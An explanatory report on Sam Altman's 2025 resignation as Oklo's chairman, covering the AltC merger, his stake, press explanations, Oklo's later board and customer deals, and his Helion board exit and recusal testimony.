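# Sam Altman's 2025 resignation from Oklo's board and the conflict-of-interest questions about his energy investments

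## Altman's positions at OpenAI and Oklo before April 2025

On 22 April 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, resigned as chairman and director of Oklo, a California company developing small nuclear reactors. His resignation was not due to any disagreement with the company, according to Oklo's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US-listed companies file to report important events. OpenAI needs very large amounts of electricity, and Oklo hopes to sell electricity to data centers. A contract between them would have put Altman at the head of the buyer while he chaired and partly owned the seller.

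### Oklo and its reactors

Nuclear engineers Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran founded Oklo in 2013. Its product is the Aurora, a fast reactor. Most nuclear plants use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast reactor leaves the neutrons at high energy, so it can use fuel that ordinary plants have used and discarded. Ordinary plants extract only about 5% of the energy in their fuel before refueling, according to Oklo's annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*). Heat pipes carry heat from the Aurora's core to a system that generates electricity using carbon dioxide instead of steam, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo plans to go public and 'accelerate business plan'*.

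Fast reactors are an old idea. The US government ran one, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, for 30 years, and Oklo cites it as proof that the technology works. Whether a private company can build many such plants cheaply is a separate question.

The planned Auroras are small, at 15 to 75 megawatts (MW) each, with versions of 100 MW and more to follow. A large conventional reactor produces roughly 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). Oklo wants to build, own and run the plants itself rather than sell them. It would sell their output under power purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy electricity from a producer over a set period. Developers often sign such contracts before the plant exists.

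Oklo had not yet built a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had turned down its first license application in 2022 and asked for more information. In July 2023, Oklo expected its first Aurora plant, at the Idaho National Laboratory, to start up in 2026 or 2027. By March 2025, it had moved the target to late 2027 or early 2028 and still had to file its new application.

Oklo had a list of prospective customers, and in March 2025 it put its order book at about 14,100 MW, nearly twenty times the July 2023 figure. A master agreement signed in December 2024 with the data center company Switch made up 12,000 MW, and two letters of intent with other data center customers added 750 MW. Roughly nine-tenths of the prospective demand therefore came from the data center industry, in which OpenAI was becoming one of the largest customers.

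### The merger with AltC

Altman met DeWitte and Cochran in 2013 and recruited them the next year to Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he then ran. In 2015 he invested in Oklo himself and became its chairman. Y Combinator's early investment was about $120,000, according to SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp. (ALCC) to Combine with Oklo in $850M Deal* (2023). By July 2023, when Oklo announced plans to go public, it had raised around $50 million in total, according to DeWitte in Paolo Confino's *Fortune* article *Sam Altman just took a nuclear energy startup public for $500 million* (2023).

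Oklo went public through another of Altman's companies, AltC Acquisition Corp. (AltC). Altman founded AltC in July 2021 with Churchill Capital, the firm of the banker Michael Klein. Altman was its chief executive and Klein its chairman. AltC was a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell company that raises money from the public, holds it in trust, and looks for a private company to merge with. The merger makes the private company public. Investors who dislike the chosen company can hand back their shares for cash.

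On 11 July 2023, AltC and Oklo announced a merger that valued Oklo at $850 million before any new cash came in. AltC would pay Oklo's owners entirely in its own shares, at $10 each. The money in AltC's trust, up to $500 million, would go to Oklo's first plant. Altman said in the announcement that a great future depended above all on "abundant intelligence and abundant energy".

A good part of the $500 million never reached Oklo. SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp* records that AltC had to complete a merger by 12 October 2023, and that its shareholders voted that month to extend the deadline to 12 July 2024. SPAC investors can usually redeem their shares at such a vote, and many evidently did. Attendance figures in AltC (2023) imply that about 64 million shares were outstanding before the extension, compared with 43.1 million by the merger vote.

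AltC shareholders approved the merger on 7 May 2024, with 31,349,134 shares in favor, 560 against and 5,504 abstaining, according to AltC's *Form 8-K* (2024). Holders of only 710 shares asked for their money back, which left about $306 million in the trust. The merger closed on 9 May, and the shares began trading in New York under Oklo's name the next day. Oklo received $276 million after fees, according to its *FY 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Oklo's former private owners held 64.7% of the votes in the combined company and were entitled to up to 15 million more shares if the stock reached certain prices within five years.

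AltC (2024) announced on the day of the vote that Altman would chair the listed company's new seven-member board. He and Klein became the only two members of its nominating and corporate governance committee.

### Both sides of one deal

Altman had a conflict of interest in this merger, which does not imply that he did anything wrong. As chief executive of AltC, he owed its public shareholders a good company at a low price, but as chairman and part-owner of Oklo, he stood to benefit from a high price. Because AltC paid in shares, a higher valuation for Oklo gave Oklo's existing owners more of the combined company and left AltC's investors with less. $850 million was not an obvious price for a business that had raised about $50 million and had neither a license nor a power plant.

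A common remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the decision. Depending on the rule or promise, a director may skip a single vote or stay out of every discussion of the other company. When Oklo and AltC announced that both boards had approved the merger, they did not say whether Altman had taken part in either board's decision.

They did describe other safeguards. Each company had its own financial adviser, law firm and nuclear regulatory counsel. According to Ocean Tomo's *Financial Advisor to AltC Acquisition Corp. in Advanced Nuclear Oklo Transaction*, AltC's financial adviser gave AltC's board a fairness opinion, a professional view on whether a price is fair to the client's shareholders. Boards routinely obtain and pay for such opinions, so this one is limited evidence that the price was fair.

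The terms for AltC's sponsor, the entity behind the SPAC, probably did more. Sponsors normally receive founder shares for very little money, and these become worthless if the SPAC finds no company to merge with, so a sponsor may prefer a poor merger to none. AltC's sponsor agreed that all 12.5 million of its founder shares would vest only if Oklo met performance hurdles after the merger, and that it would forfeit any that did not vest. This gave the sponsor a reason to care about Oklo's value after the merger, but it gave no one a reason to negotiate a lower price with Oklo's owners.

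Under New York Stock Exchange rules, AltC's shareholders voted separately on issuing shares to related parties, including in the purchase of a company in which an insider may hold 5% or more. Holders of only 2,017 shares voted against it. The sponsor's founder shares made up two-fifths of the shares at the meeting, but the proposal would have passed without them, since almost all the other shares there also went in favor. In the election of directors, holders of nearly 2 million shares withheld their votes from Altman, and holders of slightly more shares withheld them from Klein. They were the two candidates from AltC's own leadership, and none of the other five lost more than about 64,000 votes. AltC published no reasons for the withheld votes.

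The redemption of only 710 shares is poor evidence of whether the deal was fair or how hard the two boards had bargained. SPAC investors redeem when the shares trade for less than the cash held in trust, which was about $10.50 a share here, so few redemptions mean that investors liked the stock.

### What Altman owned

The ownership table in Oklo's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 13 May after the merger closed, lists Altman as the beneficial owner of 3,151,379 shares, or 2.58% of the company. Beneficial ownership covers shares that a person controls or may vote, including those held through trusts and funds. All of Altman's shares were in Hydrazine Capital II, a fund over which he had sole control. DeWitte had 9.17% and Cochran 8.94%. The largest block, 11.43%, belonged to AltC's sponsor, and the table attributes it to Klein, who controlled the sponsor's managing member.

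Altman's holding was worth about $31.5 million at the merger price of $10 a share. Beneficial ownership is based on the power to vote or sell shares, so a count of it would not include a purely financial interest in an entity that someone else controls.

### A buyer and a seller of power

OpenAI trains and runs its models in data centers, whose many thousands of chips draw power day and night. By early 2025 its plans required more power than a company can simply order from the local utility. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. The plans kept growing, and in October 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about 30 GW of computing capacity. Supplying that much power would take 400 of Oklo's 75 MW Aurora reactors running continuously.

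No one could buy power from Oklo's Aurora reactor in 2025, or for at least two years after. Any agreement between OpenAI and Oklo would have been a promise about plants that Oklo had yet to license and build. OpenAI would have gained a place in the queue for electricity that might arrive late or never. Oklo would have benefited immediately, because it had no power sales and its share price and ability to borrow or raise money depended on investors' expectations, which a famous customer would have raised.

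Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. If OpenAI had overpaid for power or committed to the wrong supplier, others would have borne the loss, while he would have shared in any gain at Oklo. His 2.58% stake in Oklo rose by about $2.6 million for every $100 million added to the company's market value.

A deal with Oklo would not necessarily have been bad for OpenAI. Data center operators that did not share a chairman with Oklo had also signed up, which suggests that a buyer could want Oklo's power on the merits. There was also at least one outside check on favoritism. Oklo had warned investors in May 2024 that a letter of intent from that February gave an earlier customer a right of first refusal and most-favored-nation terms. Depending on the wording, most-favored-nation terms can require a seller to offer the earlier customer any better price it gives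 someone else, which makes a special discount expensive. Such terms would not stop a buyer from paying too much, which was the greater worry for OpenAI.

Recusal could have dealt with some of the problem. Altman could have left the room when Oklo's directors discussed OpenAI, which is easy enough for a part-time chairman. He could also have left OpenAI's power purchases to colleagues, but that is harder for a chief executive whose company depends on finding electricity, and those colleagues would still have reported to him and known which suppliers he had invested in. He had also put $375 million into the fusion company Helion, and press reports in April 2024 named him among the backers of Exowatt, a start-up that stores solar energy as heat to supply data centers.

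## The April 2025 resignation and the reasons given

### The announcement

Oklo announced Altman's departure after the stock market closed on Tuesday, 22 April 2025. In the company's press release, he called nuclear fission essential to meeting the growing energy demands of AI. Oklo was exploring partnerships to supply clean power, particularly for AI, and Altman said, "I believe now is the right time for me to step down." Cochran, the chief operating officer, said Oklo would continue to explore partnerships with leading AI companies, "including potentially with OpenAI". DeWitte, who took over as chairman, praised Altman's part in shaping the company.

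None of the three mentioned a conflict of interest. Altman mentioned the partnerships and his resignation in the same sentence but did not explain how one led to the other. The search for customers cannot by itself explain the timing, because Oklo had sought deals with data center companies throughout 2024, while Altman was chairman. Data Center Dynamics counted five agreements with such companies that year. A deal with a company Altman ran, however, would have raised a conflict of interest.

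Altman told the board of his decision to resign on the day it took effect, and he also gave up his seat on the nominating and corporate governance committee, according to Oklo's notice to investors. Oklo filed its proxy statement the same day. US listed companies file this document before their annual meetings to describe their directors, large shareholders and dealings with insiders. Oklo's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2025) shows that Altman's term would have run until the 2026 annual meeting, so he was not due for re-election when he resigned.

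In both filings Oklo repeated that Altman had no disagreement with the company, but that statement does not explain why he resigned. Oklo used almost the same wording in the proxy statement about Chris Wright, who had left the board in February to become US energy secretary. US rules require a company to explain a director's resignation only when it results from a disagreement.

### How the press explained it

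Oklo "didn't provide a reason", Tatananni (2025) wrote that evening in *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Step Down as Oklo's Chairman*, an article for the financial weekly Barron's. But *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair*, a CNBC report republished by NBC Miami, said the move gave Oklo more flexibility to explore partnerships with OpenAI or other hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. CNBC did not explain why, but OpenAI's rivals had an obvious reason for caution. A large buyer has to tell its power supplier where and how fast it plans to build, and a rival might not want to share that with a company whose chairman ran OpenAI. Oklo had not yet signed a hyperscaler, so on this reading the resignation could help it even if OpenAI never bought anything.

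Dalton (2025) went further in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo*, published in the trade publication NucNet. Dalton wrote that Altman was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest ahead of talks between OpenAI and Oklo on an energy supply agreement, but named no source. The Financial Times had published a similar account, and others who repeated it made the supposed talks sound more certain. *Oklo In Talks To Supply Energy To OpenAI*, a post linking to the newspaper's article, refers to "potential" talks in its text but to actual talks in its title. Dalton left out "potential". In *Oklo Stock Slips After Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair*, Shanthi M (2025) wrote that the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was negotiating a deal.

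Cochran is the only named source for these accounts, and used the word "potentially". None of these reports quotes anyone at either company as saying that talks had begun, or quotes Altman as saying that he left because of a conflict. Utility Dive (2025) still treated a deal as hypothetical in May, reporting after Oklo's quarterly earnings call that Altman's departure removed a conflict of interest should OpenAI choose to buy Oklo's power.

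These accounts contain no evidence that any talks between Oklo and OpenAI began before 22 April. If they did, Altman was chairing Oklo while OpenAI was negotiating to buy from it, and he resigned too late to prevent that conflict of interest. Otherwise, he left before there was a deal for him to influence.

Avoiding a conflict of interest is the most likely reason Altman resigned. He had no disagreement with Oklo and a year left in his term, and Oklo named OpenAI as a possible partner in the release announcing his departure. But this explanation is inferred from the circumstances, and reporters who stated it as fact gave readers no way to check it.

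Cochran's quotation appears in two versions. NBC Miami, Tatananni and Dalton quote her as looking forward to continuing to work with Altman. The release on Oklo's website and Data Center Dynamics quote her as looking forward to continuing to work, with no mention of him. Several newsrooms are unlikely to have added the same words by mistake, so Oklo may have sent out one version and later changed it. Oklo would have had reason to prefer the shorter wording if it was trying to show some distance from its former chairman.

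### The share price

Oklo's shares had closed at $21.53 that Tuesday, up 5.59% as the wider market rose. At that price the company was worth $2.99 billion, according to *Oklo chairman Sam Altman steps down* (2025). NBC Miami reported that the shares fell 12% in after-hours trading, while Profit's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman steps down as chairman of nuclear startup Oklo* (2025) reported a fall of more than 11%.

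Shanthi M of Stocktwits, a social network for investors, put the loss at only about 3%. All three figures can be right if the shares fell sharply at first and later recovered most of the loss. The Stocktwits article includes data from 1:23 the next morning, hours after that session ended. Few shares trade after hours, so a few sales can move the price a lot.

A 12% fall would have taken about $360 million off Oklo's market value. If investors had expected an OpenAI contract soon, the shares should have risen on the news. Those who sold in the first minutes evidently cared more about losing a famous chairman than about the partnership Cochran had hinted at. Small investors on Stocktwits were more optimistic, and the site's measure of their sentiment went from bearish to bullish within a day.

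### What the resignation changed

Altman gave up one of eight votes on Oklo's board and his right to see its papers and attend its meetings. The board held four scheduled meetings in 2024 and the nominating committee did not meet, according to Oklo's proxy statement. The post therefore took little of his time, though a chairman's influence extends beyond formal meetings. He had waived his director's pay, so his direct financial interest in the company was his shares.

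More importantly, the resignation ended his duty to Oklo's shareholders, so after 22 April he owed loyalty only to OpenAI in any power contract between the two companies. His financial interest in Oklo could still conflict with that loyalty, because he remained OpenAI's chief executive and leaving Oklo's board did not require him to sell any shares.

Oklo's board had classed Altman as an independent director, which under stock exchange rules means one with no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. The classification mainly guards against directors who depend on the company or its managers, so it offered little protection against a director who ran a possible future customer.

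Oklo's policy for that situation required its audit committee to approve transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director, or a firm employing one, had a material interest. Committee members with no stake in the transaction had to consider, among other things, whether the terms were at least as good for Oklo as an unrelated party would have offered. Oklo's proxy statement described the policy as covering officers, directors, board nominees, owners of more than 5% of its shares, their immediate families, and firms connected to any of them, but did not mention former directors with smaller holdings. A contract with OpenAI would therefore have needed the committee's approval on 21 April, before Altman resigned, but probably not on 23 April, after he had left the board.

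### His shares after he left

Altman does not appear in the proxy statement's ownership table, although Oklo compiled it as of 7 April, when he was still chairman. The table covers directors, top executives and holders of more than 5%, and he was no longer a director by the filing date, so his absence does not mean he had sold his shares. It does mean he controlled no more than 5% of Oklo's 139,192,604 outstanding shares, which is just under 7 million shares, worth about $150 million at $21.53 each.

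The best starting point for estimating Altman's financial interest is the 3,151,379 shares that Oklo attributed to him after its merger with AltC in May 2024. If he still held exactly that number when he resigned, they were worth about $67.8 million that day. A 10% rise in the share price on news of an OpenAI contract would have added about $6.8 million to their value. A rise of that size is plausible, since the stock had just fallen 12% on the news of his departure.

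The 2024 figure may be too low. Oklo had promised its former private owners extra shares if the stock reached certain prices, and the total number of shares had grown by about 17 million since the merger. In 2024 Michael Klein, Altman's partner in AltC, controlled the 11.43% block held by AltC's sponsor. By April 2025 Klein held only 500,000 shares, so the sponsor's block had gone elsewhere. If Altman had a financial interest in the sponsor, some of those shares may have gone to him.

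Later evidence does not settle whether he kept his stake. A summary of Business Insider's *Sam Altman's resignation from the Oklo board could pay off* states that he still had one after stepping down, but does not give its size. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a court document that valued his end-of-2025 holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Oklo is not among them, but this does not show that he had sold his shares, because the list would have excluded Oklo if it had done no business with OpenAI.

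The resignation made his holding harder to follow. Under US securities law, a listed company's directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% must report their trades in its shares, usually within two business days. On 2 December 2026, Earnings Feed's *OKLO*, a page that collects these reports, showed that seven Oklo insiders had sold $3.75 million of shares over the previous two days. As a former director with a small percentage, Altman could generally sell without reporting it. If he kept his 3,151,379 shares, they were worth $22.68 each on 2 December, about 5% more than when he resigned.

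### Whether resignation was enough

Altman's resignation almost fully resolved the conflict of interest for Oklo's shareholders. He no longer had a vote on any contract with OpenAI, and DeWitte and Cochran, who were left to negotiate it, did not run OpenAI and had good reason to protect Oklo. The two, who are married, together controlled 25.3 million shares, or 18.2% of the company, worth about $545 million at the time. Their stake was roughly eight times as large as Altman's, if his holding was unchanged.

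Altman's resignation still left Oklo with a weakness, because after ten years as chairman he knew a great deal about its costs, its finances and how badly it needed a famous customer. That knowledge would be useful to someone buying its power. Former directors generally may not exploit confidential information they learned on a board, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a buyer had used it in a negotiation.

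The resignation did much less to resolve the conflict of interest at OpenAI, because its chief executive could still gain from a deal through his Oklo shares. The summary of the Business Insider article also makes this point, and adds that Altman might receive equity in OpenAI as it became a for-profit company. That equity would have given him an interest in both sides of a deal, so he would have borne some of the cost if OpenAI overpaid. But according to Reuters, he still held no OpenAI equity directly in May 2026, three years after he had told the Senate the same.

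A gain of $6.8 million probably would not have decided whether OpenAI signed a contract, given that Forbes has put Altman's fortune at $4 billion. But a small gain for him would not have limited OpenAI's possible loss. A contract for several reactors could run for decades and cost billions of dollars, so even a slightly high price would cost OpenAI far more than Altman could make from it.

In Oklo's release, Altman did not promise to sell his shares, which would have removed his financial interest, or to recuse himself from the decision at OpenAI, which would have left that interest in place. When he left Helion's board in 2026, he said publicly that he had a financial interest and would "still be recused from negotiations", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*.

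## Oklo's board and customers after Altman left

Oklo gave Altman's chairmanship to its chief executive, DeWitte, and left Altman's seat on the board empty for almost a year. Hart Energy's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Step Down as Oklo Chairman* reported that DeWitte would replace him as "chairman and member of the board", but DeWitte had been a director since the merger with AltC.

### Seven directors

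Altman was the second director to leave in three months. Chris Wright resigned on 3 February 2025 to become energy secretary, and on 4 March the board appointed two new directors, Michael Thompson and Daniel Poneman. Thompson manages Reinvent Capital, a fund that invests in technology companies. Poneman is a former deputy energy secretary who ran the uranium enrichment company Centrus from 2015 to 2023. Neither replaced Altman, who resigned seven weeks after they joined.

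On the day Altman left, Oklo filed a proxy statement that gave the number of directors as eight in one place and seven in another. It named seven: DeWitte, Cochran, Klein, Thompson, Poneman, the retired Marine general John Jansen and the former utility executive Richard Kinzley. Eight had been correct until that day, so Oklo probably updated an existing draft in a hurry. Oklo also counted five of the seven as independent but named only four, listing Klein twice. The fifth must be Thompson, whom Oklo described as independent elsewhere in the document.

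Wright's departure also raised a conflict-of-interest question. His department selected Oklo for programs to speed up construction of small reactors and fuel plants, and committed to supplying it with scarce reactor fuel, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Sherwood News' *nuke start up oklo reports disappointing q3 results*. Bank of America's analysts thought the relationship gave Oklo an edge over its rivals. Federal ethics rules determine whether Wright may take part in such decisions.

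### A chief executive in the chair

A board supervises the chief executive on behalf of shareholders, and it hires him, sets his pay and can dismiss him. The chairman runs its meetings and usually shapes the agenda. Altman chaired Oklo's board until April 2025, after which DeWitte, the chief executive, led the board that supervised him.

Many US companies let one person serve as both chief executive and chair, and Oklo has no policy against it. Oklo said DeWitte was among the directors who knew its business and industry best, and was the most capable of setting priorities and keeping the board focused on them. The same could be true of almost any founder who runs a company, and it is a good reason to have DeWitte on the board but a weaker reason to make him chair.

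Companies with a combined chairman and chief executive often appoint a lead independent director as a counterweight. Oklo had none in April 2025 and instead cited its assessments of board and committee performance.

The lack of a counterweight mattered more because DeWitte and Cochran are married. The couple ran the company, held two of its seven board seats and owned 18.2% of its shares. A committee of independent directors sets executives' pay, but it consults the chief executive about everyone's pay except his own, so it consults DeWitte about his wife's.

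The 2025 pay figures show no sign of favoritism. Cochran, who now uses the name Caroline DeWitte, had the same $440,000 salary and the same annual share grant as the chief financial officer, according to Oklo's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Her total pay fell from $2.49 million to $2.04 million, while her husband's rose from $3.65 million to $7.04 million.

Michael Klein, the co-founder of AltC, also stayed on. In April 2025 he chaired the nominating committee, and the board counted him as independent. Shareholders re-elected him at the annual meeting in June. Three weeks later, on 25 June, Oklo hired his firm as a financial adviser for a year. It agreed to pay $250,000 a quarter, plus possible further fees depending on the outcome of certain transactions.

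Oklo's audit committee approved the contract under the company's policy on dealings with insiders. By April 2026, Oklo no longer listed Klein as independent, and Poneman had taken over the nominating committee. Without Klein, four of the seven directors were independent, the minimum needed for the majority that the New York Stock Exchange requires.

### The expansion to eleven

On 10 April 2026 the board increased its size to eleven and appointed four new directors, all of whom it considered independent, according to Oklo's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026):

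- Mark Peters heads MITRE, a nonprofit that manages research centers, and once directed the Idaho National Laboratory, where Oklo is building its first plant.
- David Christian is a former chief nuclear officer at the utility Dominion.
- David Park runs the mining company Standard Lithium.
- Derek Kan is an executive at the e-commerce company Shopify and has held senior posts in the White House budget office and the Department of Transportation.

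That gave the board eight independent directors out of eleven. The board named Thompson as its lead independent director. He chairs meetings when DeWitte is absent, including those held without the company's executives, and passes the independent directors' views to DeWitte. He can also call the independent directors together without DeWitte, so they no longer depend on DeWitte to arrange a discussion of his own performance. Oklo did not list setting the board's agenda among Thompson's powers.

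Oklo did not link any of this to Altman's exit. It gave no reason for the appointments when it announced them, and its proxy statement eleven days later mentioned Altman only in connection with directors' pay. A direct link is also unlikely because the appointments came nearly a year after he left. More likely reasons are that Oklo had become a much larger company, with outside investors holding about $7 billion of its shares by June 2025, and that Klein's advisory contract had left it with few independent directors to spare.

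Oklo's board held seven scheduled meetings in 2025, up from four in 2024, and its nominating committee held three, up from none.

At the annual meeting on 3 June 2026, when Altman's term would have ended, Caroline DeWitte, Kinzley and Peters stood for new three-year terms. They were Oklo's three nominees for three seats, and withheld votes had no effect, so a single vote in favor could have elected each of them. Jacob DeWitte's seat comes up in 2027, when shareholders will vote on him for the first time since he became chairman.

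### No announced contract with OpenAI

By early December 2026, Oklo had not announced any contract with OpenAI, more than nineteen months after Cochran named it as a potential partner. The business overview in Oklo's annual report for 2025, filed in March 2026, does not list OpenAI among the company's customers and prospects. Those it lists include Meta, Switch, an Air Force base in Alaska, and three companies with non-binding letters of intent: the data center operators Equinix and Prometheus Hyperscale, and the oil producer Diamondback Energy.

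Oklo's 2026 proxy statement is more direct evidence, because it had to disclose any transaction or proposed transaction since January 2025 that exceeded $120,000 and in which an insider had a material interest. US rules generally treat anyone who was a director during the year as an insider for this purpose, which would include Altman. Oklo disclosed only Klein's advisory contract. A firm proposal from OpenAI in 2025 would probably have had to be disclosed too, although lawyers could argue about whether Altman's interest in it was material.

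A preliminary agreement could still exist in private, since Oklo's letter of intent with Equinix, signed on 16 February 2024, was confidential at first. But Oklo has a strong incentive to publicize such agreements, and evidently values them. It paid DeWitte a $250,000 bonus for his work on the Equinix letter, even though the letter did not oblige Equinix to buy any power.

Altman could have had reason to resign even though no contract followed. His resignation removed an obstacle to a deal, but OpenAI still had to want one, and Oklo could not offer power soon. AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, reports that the expected start of its first plant had slipped to 2028 or 2029. The long wait does not fully explain why OpenAI signed nothing with Oklo, because OpenAI did pursue dealings with Helion, Altman's fusion company, which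 had no commercial plant either.

### What Switch and Meta agreed to

Oklo signed its largest agreement, with Switch, in December 2024, while Altman was chairman. The full 12 GW would take 160 Aurora reactors of 75 MW each. The companies announced the agreement as a non-binding framework, under which they would sign binding contracts for individual projects later. Switch has therefore not committed to buying 12 GW, and the figure is best read as a ceiling. Oklo calls the deal one of the largest corporate power purchase agreements in history, which is a generous description of a non-binding framework.

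The agreement with Meta, announced in January 2026, is a tenth of the size but more substantial. It supports a planned campus of up to 1.2 GW in Pike County, Ohio, where Oklo had bought land the month before. Meta agreed to prepay for some of the power, which gives Oklo money to develop the site years before it can deliver any electricity.

Even this agreement is only partly binding. According to AlphaSense, Meta's prepayment and capacity reservation are binding, but there is no binding commitment to build the reactor. A full campus would need sixteen 75 MW Aurora reactors, and Oklo has not yet completed one.

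On 12 November 2026, Oklo (2026) announced contracts to buy enriched uranium from Centrus, supported by Meta's prepayment. The fuel would supply up to five Aurora reactors for several years, with deliveries starting in 2029. If all five went to Ohio, they could provide at most 375 MW, less than a third of the campus's planned capacity. Oklo did not disclose the size of the prepayment in the announcement.

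Poneman, who sits on Oklo's board, ran Centrus until 2023. Altman, by contrast, would still have been running OpenAI if he had stayed on the board while OpenAI was buying Oklo's power.

Oklo also needs a famous customer less than it did when Altman resigned. It raised $2.3 billion by selling new shares in the first nine months of 2026 and held $3.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. That should make it easier to refuse a poor offer from OpenAI or anyone else.

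### Had Altman deterred OpenAI's rivals?

One explanation for Altman's resignation was that OpenAI's rivals might not want to share their plans with a supplier whose chairman ran OpenAI. Meta, a rival that develops its own AI models, signed with Oklo less than nine months after Altman left. No such rival had signed while he was chairman, which is what one would expect if his chairmanship had put them off.

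The earlier customers are weak evidence against this idea. Switch and Equinix were willing to deal with Oklo under Altman, but they rent out data center space, which OpenAI could lease, and do not compete with it to build AI models.

But Meta had other reasons to sign with Oklo in early 2026, and might have done so even if Altman had still been chairman. It announced nuclear deals at the same time with the power company Vistra and the reactor developer TerraPower, neither of which Altman had chaired, so it was evidently seeking nuclear power from several suppliers. Oklo had also become a more attractive supplier during 2025, with land in Ohio and support from the energy department.

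The date of the agreement is also weak evidence of when Meta became interested, because large power deals can take many months to negotiate. Neither company has published a timeline of the talks. If the talks began before 22 April 2025, Altman's chairmanship did not prevent them, though it might have made Meta reluctant to sign. If they began later, his departure might have been the reason, or it might have made no difference. Meta is only one rival, so its deal is limited evidence of whether his departure mattered to rivals in general.

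Meta's decision suggests that a financial interest held by Altman would not have been enough to deter it. He had not announced a sale of his Oklo shares, so Meta had to consider that its prepayment might benefit the head of a competitor. If Altman was ever an obstacle for Meta, the more likely reason is that as chairman he could have seen Meta's plans.

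## Helion and the official inquiries into Altman's investments

Altman left the board of Helion, a fusion company, in March 2026, eleven months after he left Oklo's. Helion had signed its first agreement with OpenAI in 2024, while he chaired Helion, whereas Oklo had announced no deal with OpenAI when he resigned. His Helion stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, about 24 times the value of his Oklo shares on the day he left Oklo's board, if he still held them all then.

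### Eleven years as chairman

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, wants to generate electricity by fusing light atoms, whereas Oklo's reactors split heavy ones. *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026) reports that Helion's machine collides two bodies of plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, and compresses them with magnets. The fusion reactions change the plasma's magnetic field, which drives a current through coils around the machine, so Helion needs no steam turbine. Its prototype passed the temperature usually considered the minimum for commercial fusion, but no company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

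Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly after recruiting the company into Y Combinator, and put $375 million into its $500 million funding round in 2021, according to GeekWire. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told Blum that Altman focused on the long-term vision and would ask, "How do we move faster?"

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, agreed in 2023 to buy power from Helion's first plant. That deal had already raised questions about Altman's position, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* (2026). OpenAI made its own agreement with Helion in 2024. Reuters reported that Altman testified he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies made the agreement, and that he did not sign it.

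On 23 March 2026, Altman announced that he had left Helion's board. He said that holding roles at both Helion and OpenAI had become untenable as the companies began to explore working together "at significant scale" (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). He kept his stake in Helion and promised to stay out of any negotiations.

### What OpenAI may buy

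The news site Axios reported the same day, citing one person familiar with the talks, that OpenAI could secure a guaranteed share of Helion's output, initially 12.5%. The two sides were discussing 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. Helion expects each of its units to produce about 50 MW, so 5 GW would take 100 units and 50 GW 1,000. If 5 GW were 12.5% of Helion's output in 2030, Helion would need 800 units by then. In February it was building one plant, Orion, and had not begun to assemble the reactor.

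Helion neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokesperson told Lamba that Helion had announced no customer deals beyond those with Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor. That was consistent with Helion having signed an agreement with OpenAI two years earlier, because it had never announced that agreement as a customer deal.

OpenAI and Helion signed a second agreement in March 2026. Altman testified in May that he knew of it but was not familiar with its details. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes an April article in The Wall Street Journal, probably describes the same agreement. The agreement it describes gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 GW from Helion by 2035. This is much weaker than a power purchase agreement because OpenAI can decide not to buy. Altman said OpenAI had never bought or received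 any power from Helion, and described the 2024 agreement as a way to have the opportunity later.

Helion's schedule has since become less certain. In February, Kirtley still expected to supply the grid in 2028. By September, Helion was hedging on how soon it would sell electricity, according to *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) described doubts about the date Helion had promised Microsoft. If Helion may not deliver its first 50 MW in 2028, it looks very unlikely to deliver 5 GW by 2030.

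### What recusal covered

Altman gave this testimony on 12 May 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk was suing him and OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His complaint also alleged that Altman had steered OpenAI toward companies Altman partly owned.

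Altman said he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported.

Much of a deal happens before either of those points. Someone has to suggest the supplier, persuade colleagues to consider it, decide how much power the company needs and by when, pick the negotiators and draft the deal. Under Altman's definition, an executive could do all of this for a company he partly owned and still truthfully say he was recused. Altman did at least some of it when he brought Helion to OpenAI's board and vouched for it. He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power, which makes it hard to separate his ordinary work from a possible Helion deal.

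Altman's account of a 2024 content deal between OpenAI and Reddit shows that he thinks a recused executive can still take part in negotiations. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations while he owned a large stake in Reddit. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms, and he called this a "standard corporate recusal".

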